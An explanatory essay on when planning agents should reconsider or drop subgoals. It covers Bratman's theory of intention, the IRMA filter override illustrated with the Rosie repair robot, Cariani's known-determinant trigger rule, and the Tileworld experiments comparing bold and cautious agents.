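# How agents decide when to drop a subgoal: override rules, their design and their limits

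## What it means to commit to a subgoal and to reconsider it

People, robots and computer programs usually break a large goal into subgoals, and they can keep pursuing a subgoal after the reason for it is gone. Suppose an agent is writing a report on hospital waiting times. One chapter needs restricted data from a health authority, so the agent finds a sponsor and applies for access. Then the editor cuts the chapter. The application is still open and the sponsor still expects a draft letter, and the agent could easily spend another week getting data the report no longer needs.

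The report is the *main goal* here, and access to the dataset is a *subgoal*, a goal that an agent adopts because it expects this to help it reach another goal. A subgoal gets its value from the main goal it serves, so the editor's cut makes the dataset worthless to the agent, even though the figures are as good and as obtainable as they were the day before. Before applying, the agent had compared the restricted figures with published averages and with interviews of hospital managers. Weighing options in this way, which takes time and effort and ends in a choice, is called *deliberation*. It left the agent with a *commitment*, a settled intention that it keeps by default, without weighing it again at every step.

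*Reconsideration* means deliberating again about a commitment, which the agent may then decide to keep. *Revision* is the change of plan that follows if the agent chooses differently. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* gives the example of someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a Broadway musical in New York, and then hears that a favourite artist will play in Washington. The person reconsiders by asking whether to switch, and revises the plan, for instance by cancelling the hotel, only if they choose the concert.

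An *override rule* is a standing rule that says when an agent should reconsider or drop a commitment. "Look at the dataset application again whenever the outline changes" would have caught the editor's cut. Programmers write such rules as formulas. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes a design for language-model agents that act in a changing physical setting. The agent stores a plan with a snapshot of the world at the time of planning. A staleness score measures how much time has passed, how far the agent has moved, and how much the objects and hazards around it have changed. Once the score reaches a set threshold, the agent discards the plan and makes a new one, without checking whether the old one might still work.

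### Why an agent commits at all

An agent that could compute instantly would have much less use for commitments, since it could work out the best action afresh at each moment. Real agents are *resource-bounded*, meaning that their computation takes time and their knowledge is incomplete. Bratman, Israel and Pollack explain in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions it is reasoning from.

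The philosopher Michael Bratman had worked out the underlying account of intention, and he returned to it in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future. The first is that deliberation takes time and other resources, which limits how much an agent can deliberate at the moment of action. By deciding on Tuesday what to do on Sunday, the agent can deliberate in advance. The second is that agents need to coordinate with one another and with themselves at other times, which is hard when their future actions are undecided.

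Bratman writes in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) that plans pose problems of means, filter solutions to those problems and guide action. His example in the earlier paper is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he has settled on the flight, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he already plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine without comparing its merits. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only once his options are down to a cab or a bus after the meeting. His earlier decisions have narrowed the question enough for him to handle it.

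Meanwhile his spouse can plan to meet him on arrival. How much others benefit depends on the agent's habits as well as on the particular plan. Bratman notes that he is more willing to arrange a lunch with someone who rarely reconsiders such arrangements. Such habits also help the agent with her own projects, since a person starting work on a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if she knows that she won't treat each new doubt as a reason to give it up.

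Plans provide these benefits only if they are stable. An agent that reconsiders its plans at every turn saves no deliberation, and nobody can rely on it. But it made those plans on incomplete information, so it must also be able to revoke them. Bratman and colleagues describe this as a tension between stability and revocability. Leaving plans partial eases the tension somewhat. Someone who has planned to buy a book, but not how to pay for it, can spend all her cash at lunch and keep the plan, because she can still use a card. Leaving a plan partial doesn't help when the reason for the plan no longer exists, as with the dataset.

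*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) shows that if making a new plan took no time or other resources, the only reason to keep an old one would be that others depend on it. This is a theorem from a single-author preprint by a venture firm, and its model assumes that a successful new plan is the best one available. Today's agents fall short of that. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, on a graph-search task and a survival game called Crafter, with 100 random starts in each, varying only how often it had to write a new plan. The model did worse when it planned at every step than at some intermediate frequency, and worse again when it never planned. Both environments paused while the model was thinking, so delay can't explain the result. Paglieri and colleagues point to instability, because an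 agent that keeps producing imperfect plans backtracks and swings between subgoals. Stronger models may have less of this problem, but the experiment suggests a reason for commitment other than saving time.

Replanning also takes time in practice. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes agents whose requests for a new plan include the task, recent actions, failure records and messages from other agents. As that text grows, requests take longer and their duration becomes harder to predict.

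### Two ways to get it wrong

An agent can persist in a subgoal that no longer serves a purpose, or reconsider one that was sound. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), count both as design failures, because deliberation that changes nothing wastes effort, and an agent that never deliberates misses the occasions when deliberating would have helped.

In the dataset case, persisting clearly wastes effort, since the agent goes on filling in forms and the sponsor goes on helping. A less visible loss is that the commitment keeps ruling out other options after its purpose has gone. If the agent has set aside Thursday for a call with the health authority, it will turn down a Thursday interview that would help the report. These losses grow with every step until somebody notices that the commitment no longer serves its purpose.

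Reconsidering a sound subgoal takes time, often more than the agent expected, because other plans have come to depend on it. To reconsider the dataset, the agent must think about what would replace it, whether the replacement fits the rest of the outline, and what to tell the sponsor. Bratman and colleagues show that reconsidering can be a mistake even when it leads to a better choice. They imagine a robot, Rosie, that goes to fix a computer display and brings a replacement tube. On arrival, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable, compares repair with replacement at length, and decides on repair, which is slightly better. But the comparison took so long that Rosie would have done better to fit the new tube and move on to the next job.

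An agent can reasonably carry out an intention that it would have dropped on reflection. Donald Davidson, however, likened an intention to an interim report on what now seems desirable, and saw no general reason to act on the report once the view behind it has turned out to be wrong. Bratman replies that this ignores the effort of finding out. If the gain from switching is too small to justify the thinking needed to discover it, the agent does better to go ahead as planned.

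Some new information makes it clear whether an agent should reconsider. An agent that comes to believe it cannot get the dataset has to reconsider, because it can't rationally intend what it believes impossible. If it learns that a second chapter could also use the figures, it has another reason to continue and no reason to reconsider. The cases in between are harder. In Bratman's example, a theatre-goer finds that the tickets cost more than expected but are still affordable, or passes a string quartet concert on the way. Either discovery might change the decision. Bratman observes that people mostly handle such moments by habit, since anyone who stopped each time to deliberate about whether to deliberate would get hopelessly tangled up.

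Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose tubes are expensive and Rosie has a rule to reconsider whenever an alternative to replacement turns up. The rule will save many tubes, but Rosie will also deliberate over some that were due for replacement anyway. A stricter rule about when to reconsider would avoid those wasted deliberations but might miss a cheap repair. The best the designer can do is choose a mix of errors based on how much harm each kind does.

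### When a check pays for itself

The simplest way to make that choice is to compare the expected saving with the price. Let *p* be the probability that the subgoal has lost its purpose since the agent last checked, *S* the saving from finding out now, and *c* the cost of checking. The agent should check when

*p* × *S* > *c*.

Suppose the dataset has a 2% chance of becoming pointless at each step of the work, finding out would save 30 minutes, and checking the current outline takes one minute. After one step, the expected saving is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 minutes, less than the minute the check takes, so checking after every step is not worthwhile. After two steps, the chance that the dataset has become pointless is 1 − 0.98², or just under 4%, and the expected saving is about 1.2 minutes, so the check is worth making. If the outline is unchanged, the count of steps restarts from zero.

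When the agent should check depends heavily on how long the check takes. If it takes five minutes instead of one, the agent should wait until the tenth step. Accuracy also affects the timing. After two steps, a one-minute check that catches only 80% of lapses has an expected value of 0.95 minutes, which is less than the time it takes, so the agent should wait until the third. Override rules always involve some compromise of this kind. As Cariani points out, a check has to take less effort than full deliberation to be worth having, and a check that always predicted correctly what deliberation would decide would make deliberation unnecessary. A useful override rule will therefore sometimes raise a false alarm and sometimes miss a real lapse.

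*S* is the saving from finding out that the subgoal is dead, so an agent that already knows this should drop the subgoal without checking. Tewari proves a version of this for damaged plans, in which measuring the damage is worthwhile only if, as far as the agent knows, the result could favor either repairing the plan or replacing it.

The test is crude in one respect, since it compares checking now only with not checking at all. Waiting one more step might be better still, because a single check would then cover more steps, though the agent might also pursue a dead subgoal for longer. Schut and Wooldridge take a similar shortcut in a more general setting. Their agent deliberates when the estimated benefit of doing so exceeds the loss from the time it takes. Following earlier work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, they look only one computation ahead, because evaluating every sequence of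 computations would itself take too long. They also assume that the agent knows how its surroundings tend to change, which they concede is demanding. In the dataset example, this knowledge is the 2% figure, which a real agent would have to learn from experience or guess.

Suppose the rule says to wait until the second step before checking, but after the first step the editor writes to say that the chapter is gone. An agent that kept working because its rule did not yet call for a check would be guilty of what critics of rule-based ethics call rule-worship. Bratman avoids this by letting the habit govern only unclear cases. When dropping the plan would obviously be better, even counting the time and effort of thinking again, the agent must reconsider unless it has special reason to distrust its own judgment. He suspects that a designer of machines has more freedom. The designer wants a system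 that does well in the long run and may build in any policy that achieves this, including one that sometimes makes the machine keep to a plan against its own judgment.

Millgram, reviewing Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), reports that Bratman came to think limited resources could not by themselves explain why an agent should stick to its plan *on this occasion*. Bratman added that people care about governing their own lives, and planning is part of how they do so. Millgram is doubtful, because a battalion commander acting on orders also has to plan coherently but isn't governing himself. The argument from limited resources matters most for designing override rules, since it yields a quantitative test.

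### Override rules, precommitment and outside control

An override rule of the kind described so far is internal to the agent. It determines when the agent reconsiders, without changing the options available to it. Bratman and colleagues included one, called a filter override, in their design for a planning agent, and engineers today write others. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that carry a plan through validated steps until a trigger occurs, such as new evidence, a failed precondition or too much risk. Many language-model agents have no such explicit rule. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) discusses one, Devil's Advocate, that changes its plan in response to what happens during execution but has no durable record of its intentions and no stated rules for continuing, suspending or abandoning them.

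An agent *precommits* when it removes or penalises an option so that its later self will not take it, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. The report writer could precommit to the dataset by paying a large non-refundable fee for access, which would make giving up expensive. In Schut and Wooldridge's terms, consulting an override rule is an internal action, because it affects only the agent's own state, whereas paying the fee is external, because it changes the world. When the editor cuts the chapter, an agent with an override rule can look at the outline and stop. The agent that paid the fee can still stop, but it has lost the money. Ulysses could not have stopped, because he had removed the option rather than penalised it.

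An outside party may also be able to halt the agent without going through its deliberation. For example, if the editor withdrew the agent's permission to send requests to the health authority, the application would end even if the agent's own check had failed or the agent still thought the figures worth having. But this wouldn't help with a lapse the editor hadn't noticed. A message asking the agent to stop is weaker if the agent decides whether to comply, because the message then only triggers the agent's override rule, and the outcome still depends on how the agent deliberates.

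## The filter override in the IRMA architecture

In a 1988 paper, Bratman and colleagues invented a repair robot, Rosie, to illustrate a planning agent with a separate component for its override rules. Researchers call the design IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. The name doesn't appear in the paper, but Cariani finds it in use by 1990.

The paper combined two lines of research that had each addressed half the problem. Planning researchers wrote programs that searched for a sequence of actions to reach a given goal, and they mostly assumed that the world would not change during the search. Decision theorists compared options on their merits but took the list of options as given. A robot like Rosie has to find options and choose between them while the world keeps changing. Bratman and colleagues proposed that the agent's existing plans should limit the work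 involved in both tasks.

### Where options come from and where they go

An IRMA agent stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes. A recipe is knowledge about which actions produce which effects under which conditions. Rosie always has a recipe for replacing a picture tube, but has a plan to replace one only after deciding to do so on a particular job.

Two components propose options. The *means-end reasoner* works on incomplete plans. If an agent has decided to read a certain book today, the reasoner may propose borrowing it from the library or buying it at the bookstore. It can do this at any time, but must do it once the missing step threatens the plan. The *opportunity analyzer* proposes options in response to changes the agent perceives in its surroundings. A change may offer an unexpected way to satisfy a desire or pose a threat to avoid, so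 these options need not serve a goal the agent has already adopted.

Each option then goes through two checks that run in parallel. The *compatibility filter* tests whether the agent could carry out the option together with its existing plans. The *filter override* compares the option with stored conditions that describe which problems and opportunities are important enough to interrupt a plan. An option reaches deliberation if it is compatible with the plans or meets an override condition. The agent discards any other option without weighing its merits. The override makes no difference to a compatible option, which reaches deliberation anyway.

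Deliberation weighs the competing options that reach it and produces intentions, which the agent adds to its plans. These intentions limit which later options pass the compatibility filter.

### Following one option through

The first of Rosie's several jobs is to fix a faulty video display. Before setting off, Rosie works out that the best fix is to replace the cathode-ray tube, the picture tube in older screens. These tubes burn out regularly, and Rosie assumes that this one has, so it takes a new tube along.

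On arrival, Rosie discovers that the tube is fine and that somebody has turned off the contrast. The opportunity analyzer proposes turning the contrast up. Rosie intends to fix the display *by replacing the tube*, so this option conflicts with the plan and fails the compatibility filter. Without an override, Rosie would now replace a working tube.

But the option also meets an override condition, so Rosie reconsiders the intention to replace the tube and weighs it against turning up the contrast. Rosie drops the replacement and adopts the new option because turning a knob is far cheaper.

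The override's role ended once the option reached deliberation, because only deliberation can change the plan. If Rosie had found some reason to prefer a new tube, it would have kept its plan, and the override would still have worked as designed. The override also reopens only the intended act that conflicts with the new option. Replacing the tube is a subgoal of repairing the display, and Rosie remains committed to the repair and to the jobs that come after it.

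An agent can also lose a plan without any override. Suppose Rosie drops the new tube and it breaks. Rosie can no longer replace the old one and has to give up that intention, whether or not a better option has appeared. The plan to repair the display now lacks a means, so the means-end reasoner looks for another. If the abandoned plan had not been a step in a larger plan, Rosie would deliberate again only if it still had the original desire and a suitable opportunity came up. Bratman and colleagues leave open how the agent should monitor its plans for such failures.

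### Leaky and clogged filters

The compatibility filter saves effort only if it is much quicker than deliberation. A complete test of whether two plans can succeed together could take a long time, so Bratman and colleagues suggest testing for a few kinds of conflict that are easy to detect. For example, the filter might rule out only options that overlap in time and place with something the agent already intends to do. For an important class of cases, an algorithm can run this test in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the number of time intervals, not exponentially.

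A quick filter may be *leaky*, meaning it sometimes lets through options that conflict with the agent's plans, or *clogged*, meaning it sometimes blocks options that fit them. Suppose an agent plans to spend all its cash at lunch, and the option of paying cash for a book at four o'clock comes up. A filter that compares only times will pass this option because lunch is over by four, so it is leaky. If the agent instead plans to visit the bookstore that afternoon, a filter that treats any two errands in the same afternoon as a conflict will block a two-minute stop at the shop next door, so it is clogged.

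These errors also affect the override. A conflicting option that leaks through the filter reaches deliberation without meeting any override condition, so a very leaky filter exposes the agent's plans to the constant reweighing that the design was meant to prevent. A compatible option that a clogged filter blocks can reach deliberation only by triggering the override, and the agent may then reconsider an intention that never conflicted with it.

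### Which reconsiderations pay

Bratman and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into five situations, according to whether the option passes the filter, whether it triggers the override, and whether deliberation changes the plan or would have changed it had it taken place. They then split two of the five, because a change for the better may still be worth less than the deliberation it requires. The table lists the resulting situations with the Rosie story for each.

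| Situation | Compatible with existing plans? | Triggers the override? | Does, or would, deliberation change the plan? | Is the change worth the deliberation? | What Rosie does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Turns up the contrast and leaves the tube alone |
| 1b | No | Yes | Yes | No | Compares at length, then repairs the old tube for a slight gain |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No change | Compares at length, then replaces the tube as planned because the old one is nearly worn out |
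| 3 | No | No | No | No change | Ignores a spare tube on site that is worse than the one it brought |
| 4a | No | No | Yes | Yes | Ignores a slightly better spare, although comparing the two would have been easy |
| 4b | No | No | Yes | No | Ignores a slightly better spare, because comparing the two would have displaced important work |
| 5 | Yes | Makes no difference | The agent deliberates in any case | Not assessed | No example |

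In the paper, Rosie is *cautious* when an incompatible option triggers the override, which makes it deliberate, and *bold* when one doesn't and it continues with its plan. Caution is the right choice in situation 1a, and boldness is right in 3 and 4b. Rosie is too cautious in 1b and 2 and too bold in 4a.

In both situations 4a and 4b, Rosie fits the worse of two available tubes, and would have chosen the better one if it had stopped to compare them. The situations differ only in what the comparison would have kept Rosie from doing. Bratman and colleagues conclude that a well-designed agent should not be criticized for ending up in 4b, because deliberating and switching together would have been worse than carrying on.

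A good agent will also sometimes end up in 4a. Suppose Rosie finds a spare tube on 100 jobs, and comparing the two tubes takes four minutes each time. On five of those jobs, using the spare would save 30 minutes each in later repairs. If Rosie always compares, it spends 400 minutes to save 150. It does better by never comparing, even though it then misses five changes that would each have been worth making.

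Suppose next that the spares sometimes carry a different brand name, which Rosie can read without spending any time, and that this happens on 20 of the jobs, including four of the five where switching saves time. If the override responds to the brand name, Rosie spends 80 minutes comparing and saves 120, a net gain of 40 minutes, which is better than either of the simpler policies. But she still makes 16 useless comparisons and misses one good tube. Responding to weaker signs as well might catch that tube, but it would lead to more useless comparisons.

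Bratman and colleagues say that no architecture could guarantee that an agent avoids 1b, 2 and 4a. They add in a footnote that such an architecture would be odd even if possible, because the agent might as well skip the deliberation and take the new option.

In another footnote, Bratman and colleagues suggest that the agent might eventually adjust its own override, raising its thresholds if it notices too much fruitless deliberation and lowering them if it notices too many missed opportunities. Missed opportunities are harder to notice. An agent in situation 2 knows that it has just deliberated and changed nothing, but an agent in situation 4a never made the comparison, and Bratman and colleagues leave it to the designer or another observer to work out what it would have decided. An agent that learned only from the errors it could see would therefore tend to keep raising its thresholds. To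 correct for this, it would have to deliberate now and then about options that hadn't triggered the override.

### What the 1988 paper leaves open

Bratman and colleagues place the override in the architecture and explain what goes wrong when it is too sensitive or not sensitive enough, but they don't specify which conditions should trigger it. In their example, they stipulate that the contrast knob triggers Rosie's override and the spare tube doesn't. In their conclusion, they list overriding the filter among the procedures that designers still need, along with monitoring plans and checking compatibility.

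According to Cariani, much of the later work on agents with beliefs, desires and intentions either ignored the override or replaced it with a somewhat different problem, and one standard textbook deliberately left it out. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, did test a version of the strategy on a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes with tiles. Their override fired when a new hole was worth more than the current one by a set number of points. In 2001 there was still no consensus on how or when an agent should reconsider, according to Schut and Wooldridge. Builders of language-model agents now face the same question. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* assigns it to a "reconsideration policy", which specifies how often the agent replans and which signals prompt it to do so.

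Any answer has to respect Cariani's two constraints: the override must take less computation than deliberation, and it can therefore predict deliberation's result only imperfectly. He compares the arrangement to theories in psychology that divide human thinking into a fast, rough system and a slow, analytical one. The brand-name example shows how tight the limit on computation can be. If Rosie took half a minute to read the brand on each of the 100 jobs, she would spend 50 minutes reading, more than the 40 that the override had saved. The agent runs the check on every conflicting option, so even a little time per check adds up.

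Both constraints rest on the assumption that deliberation takes a lot of time or computation. Pollack and Ringuette pointed out that when deliberation is very simple, separate filtering may be redundant, and the agent can weigh everything each time. Cariani doubts that faster computers will make this the normal case, because many ordinary plans are open-ended. His examples are choosing when to change the subject in a conversation and planning how to finish a half-written script, neither of which has a short list of options for a program to run through.

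### A trigger that costs almost nothing

Cariani rejects a rule that would trigger the override whenever an alternative is sufficiently more desirable, all things considered, than what the agent currently intends. Such a rule would work for any task, unlike one about points and holes. Cariani's main objection is that an agent that has worked out how desirable each option is overall has already done most of its deliberating.

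He proposes looking instead at the separate factors that make an option desirable, which he calls its *determinants*. For a repair, these might include the price of the parts, the time it takes and how long it will last. Some of them cost the agent almost nothing to assess, because it knows them already or has a reliable estimate to hand. Cariani calls these the *known determinants*. The override should fire when an incompatible option is significantly better than the current intention on at least one of them:

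*dᵢ*(alternative) − *dᵢ*(current) > *τᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is the score on the *i*-th known determinant and *τᵢ* is that determinant's own threshold. Separate thresholds let a designer make the agent sensitive to small differences in price but indifferent to small differences in time. The rule never adds the scores together and leaves any trade-off between them to deliberation.

The agent doesn't have to use these determinants when it deliberates. It might choose between options by a more complicated method and keep a simplified model of its own preferences just for the override. Cariani borrows this idea from research on explainable AI, where a second, simpler algorithm gives users a rough account of what drives an opaque algorithm's decisions. He also thinks the proposal fits well with Bratman's view that people mostly reconsider, or don't, out of habit, since comparing two known scores takes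 about as little thought as following a habit. The proposal also avoids treating reconsideration as elaborate reasoning about reasoning, an approach he criticises on separate grounds.

The full version has to state which current intention the alternative competes with. Cariani does this by grouping options into questions. A question is a set of options of which the agent can carry out only one, such as the various ways of fixing a display. Write *Q*(*o*) for the question that option *o* answers, and *A*(*q*) for the answer to question *q* that the agent's plan currently contains. The override then lets through every option *o* that meets two conditions:

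- *o* is not already a means to something the plan requires, and
- for at least one known determinant *n*, *dₙ*(*o*) − *dₙ*(*A*(*Q*(*o*))) > *τₙ*.

The first condition excludes options that the agent would consider without an override. For example, an agent that plans to cook pasta and has none already considers buying some. The second condition requires *o* to beat the plan's current answer to the same question by more than the threshold on some known determinant.

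In Cariani's example, an agent on the grid of holes can fill either a 2-point hole four squares away or a 5-point hole six squares away. It deliberates and commits to the 5-point hole. A 7-point hole then appears elsewhere on the grid. All three options are answers to the question of which hole to fill, and the plan's current answer is the 5-point hole, so the gain in points is 7 − 5 = 2. With a points threshold of 1, the agent reopens deliberation and can then consider how far away the new hole is, whereas with a threshold of 3 it continues with its plan to fill the 5-point hole.

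In the same example, the formula can make the agent reconsider a hole it has just rejected. Distance is also a known determinant, and if we enter it as a negative number, so that nearer holes score higher, the 2-point hole beats the 5-point hole by −4 − (−6) = 2. With a distance threshold of 1, the 2-point hole therefore satisfies the formula as soon as the agent has finished deliberating and rejected it. The agent would have to weigh it again, and would presumably reject it again. Cariani's wording of the rule refers to a *new* prospect, which would exclude the rejected hole, but the formula has no such restriction. IRMA could add one by letting an option trigger the override only if the opportunity analyzer had proposed it since the last deliberation.

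Grouping options into questions also affects how the agent responds to threats. If the plan contains no answer to the question an option addresses, Cariani leaves the option filtered out until that question comes up in ordinary planning. Suppose Rosie smells smoke while changing the tube. Leaving the building doesn't answer "How should I fix this display?", so it can't trigger the override under that question, however well it scores for safety. It could do so under a broader question that the plan already answers, such as "What should I do for the next ten minutes?" The rule therefore works for emergencies only if the designer has included questions broad enough to cover them. Cariani mentions a more permissive version, which would compare the option with any intention in the plan, but prefers his own.

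### When the cheap dimension misleads

Cariani hasn't tested his rule in simulation and says that somebody urgently should, but the Rosie stories give some idea of how it would behave. Suppose the price of parts is a known determinant with a threshold of $30, a new tube costs $80, and the parts to repair the old one cost $5. Repair is $75 cheaper, which exceeds the threshold, so the override fires. Rosie then deliberates, realises that the old tube is likely to fail again soon, and replaces it as planned. The price difference was misleading, but because Rosie deliberated before changing its plan, it lost only the time it spent thinking.

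The rule can also fail to fire when it should. Suppose the spare tube on site costs the same as the one Rosie brought and takes just as long to fit, but lasts longer, which Rosie could learn only by looking it up. Rosie knows of no determinant on which the spare is better, so Rosie never compares the two. Cariani accepts such misses because he thinks all but the most cautious agents should avoid working out complicated matters just to decide whether to reconsider.

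That seems right for picture tubes, but the miss is more serious for the hospital report. Suppose the agent compares data sources by two known determinants, how detailed the figures are and how likely it is to get them. The restricted dataset was far more detailed than the published averages, and the health authority seemed willing to grant access. Then the editor cuts the chapter. This changes neither the dataset's detail nor the likelihood of access, so every score stays the same and the override doesn't fire. Full deliberation would show at once that the figures are now useless, but nothing prompts the agent to deliberate. Rosie's false alarm over the old tube led to only one extra deliberation, whereas this miss wastes every hour that the agent goes on working on the application.

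Cariani discusses a milder case of the same kind. An agent on the grid needs 100 points, has 99, and is heading for a 3-point hole ten steps away when a 1-point hole appears five steps away. The new hole would get the agent to its goal sooner, but it is worth less than the 3-point hole and may not be near enough to pass the distance threshold. Cariani's remedy is to make reaching 100 points a separate determinant. The report writer could similarly score each possible task on whether the current outline has a use for it. After the cut, the dataset application scores 0 and an interview for a surviving chapter scores 1. The interview then triggers the override as long as the threshold is below 1 and both tasks count as answers to the question of what to work on next.

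The remedy in both cases is to include the main goal among the things the agent can check quickly. This is easy when the goal is a points total or a chapter in an outline, and harder when the agent would have to deliberate at length to find out whether a subgoal still serves the main goal. The designer also has to think of this beforehand, because an agent that scores its options only on detail and ease of access will finish the application.

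## Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld experiments

Bratman and colleagues didn't say how easily an override should fire. One way to find out is to compare agents that differ only in their override rules, and Pollack and Ringuette created a simulated world, Tileworld, for this purpose. A single agent moves around a square grid, one cell at a time, and earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a set number of points, and obstacles block some of the cells. Holes appear and disappear at rates the researcher sets, so the hole the agent is heading for may vanish before the agent gets there, or a more valuable one may open nearby.

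The agent's main goal is a high score, and its subgoal is to fill a particular hole. Pointless deliberation and sticking to a bad target both lower the score. Pollack and Ringuette had in mind a robot that carries messages around an office, but the grid leaves out nearly everything that would make such a robot hard to study. The agent knows where every hole is and what it is worth, no other agents interfere, and the main goal never changes. If two agents differ only in when they reconsider, and one scores higher over many runs, the researcher can attribute the difference to the rule for reconsidering.

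### A threshold measured in points

Pollack and Ringuette gave their agent the IRMA design and tried two ways of deliberating. The simpler one picks the hole with the highest score. The other also considers the work involved, by calculating a "likely value" for each hole *h*:

*LV*(*h*) = *score*(*h*) / (*dist*(*a*, *h*) + Σ 2 × *dist*(*h*, *tᵢ*))

Here *dist*(*a*, *h*) is the agent's distance from the hole, and the sum covers the tiles *tᵢ* needed to fill it. Each tile's distance counts twice because, roughly, the agent has to walk out to the tile and push it back. For example, a 6-point hole four steps away, with its tile three steps from the hole, has a likely value of 6 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. A 9-point hole ten steps away, with its tile four steps from the hole, has one of 9 / (10 + 8) = 0.5. The simple method chooses the 9-point hole, while the likely-value method chooses the 6-point one.

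The override ignores distance and compares only the holes' points, with a threshold *v* for the difference. If the agent is heading for the 6-point hole when the 9-point hole appears, the difference of 3 passes a threshold of 2, so the agent deliberates. It then keeps its original target because that hole's likely value is higher. With a threshold of 4, it would have kept the target without deliberating. The threshold can also be negative. Setting *v* to minus infinity makes the agent deliberate about every new hole, which is as cautious as it can be.

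This first version of the grid had a weakness as a test of override rules. Pollack later explained in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that the agents had only one kind of goal and earned the same score however they filled a hole. This left them very little to deliberate about, so it was hard to study the benefits and drawbacks of extra deliberation.

### Reconsidering by the clock

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the grid further, so that an agent fills a hole just by reaching it. They also replaced the points threshold with a timetable. A cautious agent reconsidered at every tick of the clock, a middling agent after a fixed number of ticks, and a bold agent only when it had completed its current intention. (Cariani would rather call the last kind "stubborn", since one might think it bolder to change one's plans.)

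Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering decisions that were still sound. When it changed very fast, cautious agents did better, because a target chosen a few steps earlier had often disappeared or a better one had appeared, and bold agents kept heading for the original target.

Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer version of Tileworld. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and the agent earned more points by matching them. It could carry several tiles at once, but this burned fuel faster, and it had to refill at a "gas station". It could also earn points by stockpiling tiles at certain places. So the agent had several kinds of goals to choose from, and better and worse ways to reach each one. Pollack also returned to the method of filtering options proposed in the 1988 paper.

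Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each of the 154 combinations. Each run lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time the agent needs to move one step. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed, and the most committed one seldom reconsidered before completing its plan. She compared the agents on *effectiveness*, their normalised score.

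The most committed agent did better on average at every rate of change. The gap was not enormous and depended on how fast the world changed. The *t*-statistic, which compares the difference between the averages with the scatter in the scores, rose from 1.1 in the slowest world to 7.0 at a rate of 20, then fell to 0.7 in the fastest world, at a rate of 60. The differences in the slowest and fastest worlds could therefore be due to chance. Scores varied a great deal in the slowest world because an agent could sometimes complete every task, while both agents failed at nearly everything in the fastest.

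Pollack explains the rise and fall in the benefit of commitment by two effects that both grow as the world speeds up. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so filtering them out helps little. As the world speeds up, there are more options and less time to respond, so commitment helps more. But in a fast world the agent completes only a small share of the available tasks, so choosing good ones matters more, and an agent that filters out new options misses some of these. She also found that, beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed no longer helped and making it less committed no longer hurt.

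These results differ from Kinny and Georgeff's in one respect: Pollack's cautious agent never overtook the bold one, even in the fastest worlds. The studies used different grids and rules, so several things could explain this. One likely reason is that Pollack's agent had more to think about each time it deliberated.

### What planning time does to the comparison

In a study published in 2000, Schut and Wooldridge compared bold and cautious agents on a simplified grid. They varied how fast the grid changed, how much of it the agent could see, how reliably its actions worked, and whether forming a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. In 2001 they repeated the comparison with agents that could see the whole grid and whose actions always worked, and added a third agent that computed for itself when to reconsider.

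The grid was 20 cells wide. Every hole was worth 10 points, so the agent went for the nearest one. Pollack and Ringuette's override would never have fired here with a threshold of zero or more, since no hole was worth more than any other. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 steps of the world's clock, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 steps. A setting called *dynamism*, which ranged from 1 to 80, controlled how fast the world's clock ran relative to the agent's. Each run lasted 15,000 time steps, and there were 25 runs for each setting. Effectiveness was the agent's score divided by the highest possible score.

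When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. If dynamism is the number of world steps per agent step, an average hole at a dynamism of 28 lasts about 21 agent steps, roughly the width of the grid. At a dynamism of 80, it lasts seven to eight steps.

Boldness helped even when planning was free, which is a little odd because the bold agent can't have been saving time. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should stick with a plan when the world is unlikely to change. That explains why replanning would be unnecessary, but not why it would do harm. Perhaps picking the nearest hole is such a crude method that an agent makes more mistakes when it picks more often. That would fit the language-model experiments described earlier, where constant replanning did harm even though thinking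 took no time.

The cautious agent performed worst when planning was slow. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and forming a plan takes four. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 steps. The cautious agent plans before every move, so it needs 10 × (4 + 1) = 50 steps. At a dynamism of 28, the average hole would be gone long before that. How fast the world must change before caution works better therefore depends on how long planning takes, which may also be why Pollack's cautious agent never did as well as the bold one.

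### From a fixed habit to a computed choice

In all these experiments except the one with the third agent, the designer chose the reconsideration rule in advance. That works if the designer knows how fast the world will change. An agent that may end up in either a slow or a fast world would do better to adjust its own level of commitment.

Schut and Wooldridge start from a standard control loop for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. On each pass, the agent

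1. observes the world and updates its beliefs
2. runs a test called *reconsider*
3. if the test returns "true", works out its options, chooses among them, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits
4. carries out the next action in its plan, if one remains, and removes it from the plan.

A cautious agent is one whose test always returns "true". A bold agent's test returns "false" until the plan is finished.

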